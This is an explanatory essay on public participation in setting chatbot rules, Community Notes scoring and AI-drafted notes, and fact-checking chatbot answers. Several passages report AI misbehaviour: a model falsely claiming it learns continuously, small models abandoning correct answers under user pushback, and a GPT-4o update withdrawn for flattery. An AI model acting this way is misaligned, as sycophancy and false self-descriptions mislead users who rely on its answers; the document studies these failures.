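People are surveyed when they give opinions on rules or answers that others wrote, and the organisers choose how to use the results. They propose rules when they can add their own to the list. They deliberate when they learn about an issue and discuss it together before giving their views. They decide when their vote binds whoever runs the model.

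These powers don't always come in that order. An organiser can let people propose rules without having them talk to each other, or have them discuss options they can't change.

The developers of Apertus surveyed Swiss residents, but only asked them to rate a finished charter. OpenAI's 2025 survey went slightly further by letting participants write their own criteria for a good answer, but the company drafted the rules. In Taiwan, 447 citizens deliberated on options that the organisers had prepared. Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, let people propose rules and vote on them. It came closest to letting the public decide, although the researchers chose how many rules would pass and applied them only to a research model.

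| Exercise | Participants | Degree of influence | Who settled the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss charter survey | 163 | Surveyed | The developers |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 | Surveyed, with some proposals | OpenAI |
| Taiwan's assembly | 447 | Deliberated | The government and the companies |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | Proposed rules and voted on them | The vote, within limits the researchers set |

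### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic staff chose the original principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained what they believed was the first language model to use principles from the public instead.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not also match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of spam.

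The participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions from large groups. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. After 30 votes, participants could add their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

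The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements asked for the AI to be up to date with current events. This is reasonable to want from a chatbot that answers questions about elections, but a principle cannot supply news that the model has not been given.

### The consensus score

If the researchers had simply chosen the statements with the most votes, a large group could have outvoted a small one. They used a score called group-aware consensus instead. Polis first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. In this case there were two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score of a statement *s* is

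C(s) = Πⱼ (aⱼ + 1)/(nⱼ + 2),

where aⱼ is the number of people in group *j* who agreed with the statement, nⱼ is the number in that group who voted on it (including those who passed), and Π means that the fractions for all the groups are multiplied together. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from counting as unanimity. If only one member of a group has voted, and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

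Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement and 60 in each agree. The score is 61/102 × 61/102, or about 0.36. If 90 people in one group and 30 in the other agree with a second statement, its score is 91/102 × 31/102, or about 0.27. The statements would tie in an ordinary count, since 120 of the 200 people agree with each, but the first scores higher because it has majority support in both groups. This is a form of bridging, which favours statements approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

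The lowest score among the statements in the constitution was 0.723. With two groups, a statement would reach that score if about 85 percent of each agreed. If one group agreed unanimously, about 72 percent of the other would still have to agree.

The score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 5 of the 100 people in each group object fiercely to a statement, the statement still scores about 0.89. The high threshold also keeps matters that divide the public out of the constitution. One statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and neither passed.

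### From votes to a trained model

The researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring statements to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, and this determined the threshold. They merged similar statements and reworded the results, which produced 75 principles. Most begin "Choose the response that...", because during training a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle.

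This rewording weakened a rule about accuracy. The original statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. The reworded principle was to choose the response that is "least likely to provide information without high confidence". An instruction to abstain when unsure became a choice between two responses, both of which might be guesses. The original statement was one of the 21 that the researchers had written, so the public approved this rule but didn't propose it.

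About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, balance and access for people with disabilities. It had several principles about telling the truth, and others about admitting flaws and encouraging users to consult other sources. But one principle favoured the response most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation", which could keep a model from correcting a Minnesotan who wrongly assumes that registration has closed. Huang and colleagues didn't rank the principles, so they left such conflicts to the model.

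The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. Both learned to be helpful from the same human feedback. Training applied the constitutions only to prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, so the public's principles about truth probably had little direct effect on how the model answered ordinary factual questions. The charter behind Apertus has the same weakness.

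On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the public model got 72.3 percent right and the standard model 72.4 percent. They also scored nearly the same in school mathematics. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, though that difference was barely statistically significant. The public model's clearest advantage was on a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. It showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories, including disability.

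The public model's answers to opinion surveys matched those of every American political group slightly less closely than the standard model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model answered that it had no view on controversial claims. When asked whether climate change is real, the standard model again gave no view. The public model's answer began much the same way but then gave the scientific consensus.

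The public model answered another prompt, about whether it could learn new things, by saying that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. The standard model correctly answered that its knowledge came from its training and didn't change with new experiences. Huang and colleagues link the public model's answer to a principle that had passed a demanding vote and favours responses indicating "learning from mistakes and improvement". The participants presumably wanted a chatbot that improves, but training on this principle seems to have taught the model to claim falsely that it does.

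These examples don't show how often either model would correct a falsehood or state one, because the researchers chose the prompts for contrast. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely each model followed its constitution.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, and explained the rankings. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

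To compare these preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses based on its interpretation of the document. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

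The 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking read the Model Spec, so the model might often agree with people whatever the document said. OpenAI could measure the document's contribution by having the model rank the responses again without it.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. A researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes, and separately a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. They were less likely to change rules with higher levels of authority.

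One of the changes OpenAI adopted in its Model Spec concerned political persuasion. The older text allowed general persuasive content if it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text clarifies that this applies to material for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI. The wording appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which gives a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of what the model may write. The change clarifies what a user can ask for, but it doesn't require the claims in the speech to be true.

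Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI turned this down because it thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great. Many wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI supported in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

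The restriction on tailored content applies even when people ask the model to persuade them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the opponent, but not arguments tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

It is unclear how much else the survey changed. In its September 2025 release notes, OpenAI attributed "several other improvements" in the Model Spec to this public input but didn't list them. The October version also has an example in which the model criticises conversion therapy as lacking scientific support. This fits one of the areas where participants had disagreed with the document, but nothing in the example shows whether it came from the survey.

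In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published in *CoVal* the criteria that the participants had written or rated, about 15,000 for 986 prompts. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the condensed criteria called for evidence from real trials, a thorough account of the arguments on both sides and a discussion of whether people would work less.

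To test whether such criteria predict people's preferences, OpenAI had 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria gave one response a higher score than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs, so they predict the average preference better than any one person's. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed criteria often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

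### Taiwan's assembly

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning the accuracy and reliability of what people read. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, a summary by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, confirms that 447 citizens took part. Most of the detail comes from the organiser's own account, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

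The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, from which they selected participants by age, gender and region. The participants received an expert-reviewed booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. They then discussed the proposals in 44 small groups, where software managed speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. Each group could question a panel of eight experts.

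Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. The ministry counted a rating of 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should have AI systems that violate integrity standards suspended until reviewed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
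| Platforms' generative AI should use diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Its primary source should be internationally accredited information | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| Platforms should send corrections to users who have encountered misinformation | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the AI algorithms they use on content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

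Support for most proposals fell slightly, which the ministry describes as a move towards more cautious views. Support for disclosing algorithms fell more, by a third. Participants' scores on a short quiz rose by about half a question on average. The assembly compared participants only with their own earlier answers, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the booklet, the experts or answering the same questions twice.

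The ratings also let people avoid the main choice. The assembly's first topic was whether to rely more on self-regulation by platforms or on government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3 percent wanted the platforms to have primary responsibility and 86.2 percent wanted the government to have it, so at least 71.5 percent supported both. A question that made people choose would have been more useful to a government deciding who should act.

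Another proposal was for Taiwan's AI evaluation centre, which had opened the previous December, to test whether language models meet standards for information integrity. The proposal had 87.9 percent support after the discussions. On 17 April, international technology companies discussed the citizens' concerns and expressed willingness to submit their models to the centre, but this did not commit them to changing how the models answer.

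The ministry also connects the assembly to a draft law against fraud that barred fraudulent content from online advertisements and required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. The ministry says these measures meet the public's expectations, but this doesn't show that the assembly caused them. They also concern advertisements, so they wouldn't affect a chatbot that gives the wrong voting deadline.

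### What people want from a model's answers

Participants in all these exercises favoured factual answers. The Swiss residents ranked knowledge and reasoning as the most important part of the charter, and the American public constitution focuses more on objectivity than Anthropic's. In OpenAI's survey, honesty and objectivity were among the principles people agreed on most. People disagreed more about what a model should decline to write.

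Even people who are divided on an issue can agree on how a model should discuss it. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten projects the company funded to test ways of involving the public. One, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants on several subjects, including vaccine information. Each guideline from its American sessions had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

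But every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who strongly opposed stopping an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. A majority vote could overrule them without changing their minds. Another team, Inclusive.AI, gave participants voting tokens to distribute among statements to show how strongly they felt. Its participants considered such methods more democratic and fair, as long as everyone had an equal say.

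Some widely shared wishes conflict in practice. The Taiwanese participants wanted generative AI to use diverse sources and also to rely primarily on accredited ones, but doing both may not be possible on a question such as vaccine safety. OpenAI's participants also produced conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was that it should provide Islamic context.

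The choice of answers also limits what a survey can find. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that the responses usually compared are too similar to reveal the main differences in people's values. If all four responses to a question are cautious, for example, a ranking can't show that someone wanted a blunt one. The paper proposes deliberately generating responses that differ. The researchers used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

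### Whether public input makes rules legitimate

OpenAI names legitimacy as a key goal of its survey. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people with different moral views may accept principles that come from a fair procedure. For public input to give a rule this legitimacy, the participants should resemble the people the rule affects and understand what they are judging. They should also have real power over the result, and someone should keep revising the rule as opinions and circumstances change.

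None of the samples fully represented a model's users. Anthropic's models have users in many countries, but its experiment included only Americans who already knew about generative AI. OpenAI's survey was more international but excluded people who can't read English. Taiwan's participants matched the population by age, gender and region, yet 88 percent had a college or postgraduate education and 93 percent used a computer or the internet at work. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them view models' behaviour more favourably in general. Company staff are arguably even less representative, which is a good reason to consult the public, but it doesn't justify letting a thousand Americans set rules for users in other countries, such as Kenya.

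Participants' understanding of the issues varied more. Like the Swiss residents, the participants in Collective Constitutional AI judged only the wording of rules, without seeing how a model would apply them. OpenAI's participants saw actual answers but judged each one separately. The company notes that they ranked responses about erotica without considering child safety. Taiwan did the most to inform people, and this mattered for algorithm disclosure. Support fell from 83 percent to little more than half after an afternoon of discussion, a change that a survey beforehand would have missed.

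Participants with more information had less power over the rules. In Taiwan, neither the government nor the companies had to follow the citizens' views. OpenAI could reject any proposal, and it turned down tailored political content despite public support. It had a reasonable argument, because people who rank one persuasive message at a time can't see how millions of such messages might affect an election. But an operator that can always overrule the public is only consulting it and remains responsible for the rules. The votes in Collective Constitutional AI had more effect on the text, although the researchers set the threshold, merged the statements and wrote some of them.

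Revision matters because opinions can change often, sometimes from one day to the next, as many of the teams that OpenAI funded found. In the Collective Dialogues sessions, an average of 85 percent supported a clause calling for regular policy updates. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since its survey, but it didn't ask participants to approve the changes it drew from their answers. Participants who returned for the later study ranked new responses but did not vote on rules.

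Taking part can still increase trust. In Taiwan, the share of participants who trusted the ministry rose from 59 to 68 percent. This doesn't show that the other 23 million or so residents, who didn't take part, would trust its decisions more. The case for legitimacy is stronger for a local service, such as a city's chatbot, because the sample could include the people who use it and the city could promise in advance to adopt what they decide.

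### Whether public input makes answers more accurate

None of these studies measured whether rules written with the public reduce false answers to the questions people ask chatbots. The closest was the MMLU comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which the public and standard models differed by a tenth of a percentage point. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so it doesn't measure whether a model repeats a rumour, corrects a false premise or says it doesn't know. Hitzig and colleagues measured whether people preferred a response, but people can prefer a persuasive response that is wrong. Taiwan's quiz tested only the citizens' knowledge.

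A fairly simple direct test would be to train two models that differ only in their constitutions, as Huang and colleagues did, but apply the principles to factual questions as well as harmful requests. Researchers could then ask both models the same questions with known answers, such as each state's registration deadline, and count the correct answers, abstentions and false claims. Some questions should contain a false premise, to test whether the public's wish for a friendly chatbot that goes along with the conversation makes a model less willing to correct people.

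## Whether users can decide what is true

Anyone who gives users a say over accuracy has to separate questions of value from questions of fact. Users can vote on how a chatbot should address people, but their votes can't change the date Kentucky closed voter registration.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

Suppose a thousand residents decide that their city's chatbot should use plain language and not give opinions on candidates. Their decision is a good reason to build it that way, because they will live with the result. If the same residents vote that Minnesotans can't register on Election Day, they are wrong, and a chatbot that repeated this claim would keep people from voting.

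A vote can still be evidence about a fact, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when it is. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. Many people who learned Minnesota's old rule on absentee witnesses won't know that it changed in 2024, so a large vote on that rule could easily go wrong. Errors also stop being independent when voters copy one another or follow the same party.

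Some questions mix value and fact, such as which sources count as reliable. Anyone with enough time can check how often a newspaper's reports turned out to be false and whether it corrected them. But people also have to decide which errors matter most, and whether an outlet that is accurate but covers only one side should qualify. The public could set these criteria and leave the operator to measure each source against them. If the public voted on the sources directly, a popular outlet could win despite a poor record. There is little to vote on for a voter registration deadline, because state law sets the date and the election office publishes it.

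The public can decide how likely a claim should be to be true before a model states it flatly, because that is a question of value. How likely the claim actually is to be true is a question of fact. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, for example, the public could set the penalty for a wrong voting deadline at 19 points, so that the model should answer only if it is more than 95 percent sure. But a vote can't make the model right 95 percent of the time, so the operator has to test its accuracy on questions with known answers.

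### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers on the social network X already judge disputed claims in large numbers. In its Community Notes system, contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Early on, the system recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful, which meant that a large group of like-minded people could push its own notes through. In *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the bridging method that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating as

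r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ the leniency of rater *u*, and iₙ the helpfulness of note *n*. The last term measures the match of viewpoints and is positive when the rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ have the same sign. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings, without labels for anyone's politics. In practice, negative values mostly correspond to the left and positive ones to the right, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

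The program searches for the values that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03, each multiplied by the square of the value). When either could explain a note's good ratings, the program therefore attributes them mostly to viewpoint. X displays a note only if its helpfulness, iₙ, is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

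Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater has a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right). Raters on the right find a note helpful and raters on the left do not. If we ignore the penalty for a moment, the values have to satisfy

0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0,

so iₙ is 0.2 and fₙ is 0.5. X doesn't display the note. The result is the same if 90 of 100 raters are on the right, although the note would then have 90 percent approval and would have passed the old rule.

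If nobody on the left rates the note, only the first equation remains, and any iₙ and fₙ that add up to 0.7 satisfy it. The solution is then the pair with the lowest penalty, in which fₙ is five times iₙ and iₙ is about 0.12.

| Raters on the left | Raters on the right | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| Not helpful | Helpful | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
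| No ratings | Helpful | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |

Even the note that both sides like needs enough ratings to pass. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With 12 real ratings, the first note in the table scores 0.7 × 12/(12 + 8.97), or just over 0.40, but with 11 it would fall short.

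The formula rewards agreement across a divide, as the consensus score of Collective Constitutional AI does, and has no term for truth. It can therefore pass a false note that both sides believe or fail a true one that offends one side. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, identifies the underlying assumption that consensus among diverse contributors acting in good faith can approximate accuracy. The board doubts that this holds in countries where organised groups run many accounts. Laprevotte cites simulations suggesting that 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes by coordinating.

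A single left-right scale can also miss the division that matters. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second dimension hardly improved the predictions, but their contributors were all in the United States. The Oversight Board warns that in countries where people divide by religion, language or caste as well as party, majority groups could agree on a note that misleads people about a minority.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage of the notes

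Medical professionals who checked 205 notes about COVID-19 judged 97 percent of them accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). This is a strong result, but it covers only one subject, and some of the credit belongs to professional fact-checkers, whose work contributors often rely on. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), by contrast, an AI-based checker disputed the correctness of 14 percent of the health notes that raters had found helpful. Typical faults were sources that didn't support the note's claim and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The checker may have been wrong in some of these cases.

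Notes also have to appear on the right posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Contributors had written critical notes on 25.4 percent of the posts that Grok judged false, and 27.5 percent of the posts with these notes displayed one. About 7 percent of all posts judged false therefore carried a visible critical note, compared with under 2 percent of those judged true. If Grok's verdicts are right, visible critical notes are more common on false posts than on true ones. More than a third of the notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

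Low coverage is the bigger weakness. Only 13.55 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever show one, and it takes 26 hours on average to appear, according to *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026). By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 percent of notes that initially qualified for display later disappeared, more often on subjects such as health and politics.

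NewsGuard examined false claims about the US midterms in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that Community Notes had left 93.1 percent of them unflagged. Voters who took the absence of a note to mean a post was accurate would usually have been wrong about these claims.

Part of the delay comes from a shortage of ratings rather than disagreement. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undisplayed notes that met every condition tested except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would have reached it with more ratings of the same quality, but 44 percent of the older notes in that third got no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a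 replay of past data, this rule published nearly 36,000 additional notes, which outside raters found about as helpful as the notes that only X's method had published. However, it published only three quarters of the notes X's method chose, and nobody has tried it on the live platform, where people could adapt to it.

### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside programs propose notes, which human contributors then rate as usual. Li and Bakker ran one such program for three months. It searched the web, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and published 1,614 notes. On average, raters of all political leanings marked its notes helpful more often than human notes. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right.

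X nevertheless displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. The human notes had usually come first and so collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. The AI notes had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to cite.

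AI now writes a large share of the Community Notes shown on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes displayed in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60 percent of the time. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the year after X admitted AI writers. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no human proposal, so the AI notes didn't merely replace human ones.

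These figures measure raters' approval, which the AI note writer is built to win. X trained one of its drafting models on notes that people had found helpful, and filters discard drafts that raters seem likely to reject. After submission, another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes. Some filters examine the sources, but an error that raters tend to overlook could still get through. No experts checked the AI notes for accuracy in these two studies, whereas the doctors did check the COVID-19 notes.

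Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Contributors still decide which notes appear, but X increasingly decides which notes they can choose from.

A chatbot could not easily copy Community Notes. Thousands of people see the same post on X, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so there are seldom enough people to rate it. An operator could have people rate standard answers to common questions, but looking up the law would be a quicker way to check a registration deadline.

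### What personal settings should change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users save custom instructions, which the program adds to each new conversation. The user alone sets these instructions and reads the answers, and can reasonably choose the language, length, tone and level of detail. Users can also state their values. Someone who cares more about privacy than convenience should get different advice on which phone to buy.

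The facts should stay the same. If one Minnesotan writes "I'm a conservative" in their settings and another writes "I'm a progressive", both should learn on 20 October that they can still register on Election Day. Both should also get answers stated with the same confidence and hear about the same important evidence against a claim.

An instruction about style can accidentally change the factual content of an answer. A user who writes "be brief and skip the caveats" probably wants to avoid routine warnings. But if the model drops the words "unless you live in North Dakota" or "I'm not sure this is current", it changes what the answer claims. A sensible rule would be to keep any doubt that could affect what the user does, in as few words as possible. A user may also ask for answers only from a favourite newspaper. The model can comply, but it should say so if the newspaper is out of date or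 better evidence contradicts it.

OpenAI's rules allow more than this, since a user can explicitly ask for a "different factual stance". That seems harmless for a game or debate exercise the user has just requested. A saved setting is riskier, because the user may forget it and later read the answers as sincere. A publicly run service has good reason not to offer such a setting, because people could easily mistake its answers for official advice.

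### Models that give up a right answer

A user can sometimes change a model's answer just by insisting, without a saved setting. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. They then pushed a particular wrong answer in up to four steps: contradicting the model, asserting the wrong answer confidently, insisting again and appealing to an authority.

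Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, adopted the wrong answer on 300 of 313 questions. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate fell from 90 percent for the smallest model to 55 percent for the largest. These rates don't carry over to leading chatbots, because even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and none had answered more than a fifth of the original questions correctly in both wordings.

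Dutta and colleagues also asked the question again after the model had given in. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Starting a new chat would therefore help with this model, but it may not help with others. Across six larger models accessed through online services, 79 of 87 answers were right in the same conversation and 75 in a new one.

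Models tend to give in more often when a user repeats a wrong opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found this in all three models tested, comparing opinions that came up over several rounds with opinions that came up once.

The evidence conflicts on whether pushback also leads models to fix mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no new content turned right answers into wrong ones but did not repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models whose replies were too short to finish their reasoning treated pushback mostly as a reason to change the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Models with enough room corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Tests that force short replies may therefore exaggerate the harm from pushback.

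Whether pushback improves accuracy also depends on how often the model's first answer is right. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the model abandons after pushback, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Pushback improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *a*. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, *b* has to be more than four times *a*. If it abandons 10 percent of its right answers and corrects 30 percent of its wrong ones, it loses 8 right answers in 100 and gains 6. More accurate models have more right answers to abandon, so they need to be more resistant to pushback that gives no reasons.

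Language models should change an answer when the user adds a fact that makes it wrong, such as "I'm in Kentucky." If the user only replies "No, registration is closed," the model has reason to check its source again but not to change its answer.

### Users' error reports

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some let users explain what was wrong. If someone reports an incorrect election deadline, the provider's staff can check it with the election office, replace the outdated page that the chatbot retrieved, and add the question to the tests they run before the next release. They can also use the ratings in training, where it is much harder to check whether each complaint was justified.

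This last use can backfire, because people also reject true answers they dislike. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI believed that the ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

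The number of reports is a poor measure of accuracy. Users can't report errors they don't notice, and a drop in complaints may only mean that people have stopped bothering to report them. To find out whether acting on reports reduces errors, a provider would have to check a random sample of all answers, reported or not, before and after. The federal guidance calls for sellers to give agencies a way to report bad answers, but it doesn't ensure this kind of check.

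In X's collaborative notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 19,000 versions. Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgement, which is roughly the distinction a fact-checking system should make. Almost half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim.

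Later versions of the collaborative notes scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, particularly after someone had challenged a claim. But only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes qualified for display, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9 percent of human ones, partly because few people rated them and most raters didn't return to rate the revisions. De and colleagues did not measure whether the revised notes contained fewer errors. The helpfulness score may be a poor guide to accuracy, since suggestions with links or checkable claims raised it no more than other suggestions did.

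## Checking an answer claim by claim

A provider has to compare answers with evidence to find out which are wrong, because ratings and complaints only show which ones users dislike or doubt. A long answer is hard to mark as right or wrong because its sentences often contain both true and false details. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40 percent of the sentences in the ChatGPT biographies they studied mixed supported and unsupported information. The usual accuracy check therefore splits an answer into single claims and checks each one.

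### The steps, with an example

Suppose that on 20 October 2026 a chatbot gives a Minnesotan this answer:

> Minnesota no longer accepts online registrations for the November election, but you can still register at your polling place on Election Day. It is the only state that allows this, and queues are usually shortest in mid-morning. If you vote by absentee ballot, your witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

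A language model first splits the answer into claims, in this case five. The last sentence has to stay whole because splitting it at "or" would produce two claims the answer doesn't make: that the witness must be a registered voter, and that the witness must be a notary.

The model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, it changes "It is the only state that allows this" to "Minnesota is the only state that lets people register to vote on Election Day," because a search for the original words would find nothing useful. "The November election" also needs a year, or a page about the 2024 election might seem to confirm a claim about a different one.

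Next, the program searches for evidence on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A model reads each claim alongside the passages found and judges whether they support it, contradict it or leave it undecided.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota no longer accepts online registrations for the election of 3 November 2026 | The online deadline has passed | Supported | Keep |
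| Minnesotans can register at their polling place on 3 November | State rules allow it | Supported | Keep |
| Minnesota is the only state that lets people register on Election Day | Nevada allows it too | Contradicted | Remove |
| Queues at Minnesota polling places are usually shortest in mid-morning | None found | Undecided | Remove, or say that it is unconfirmed |
| The witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Old pages agree, but any adult US citizen now qualifies | Contradicted | Correct |

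Finally, the model revises the answer: "Minnesota no longer accepts online registrations for the November election, but you can still register at your polling place on Election Day. If you vote by absentee ballot, any adult US citizen can be your witness." A thorough program would check this version too, because rewriting can introduce new errors.

The claim about the witness is the hardest to check. A program that found only an old page would mark it as supported, and one that found both rules would have to work out which was current.

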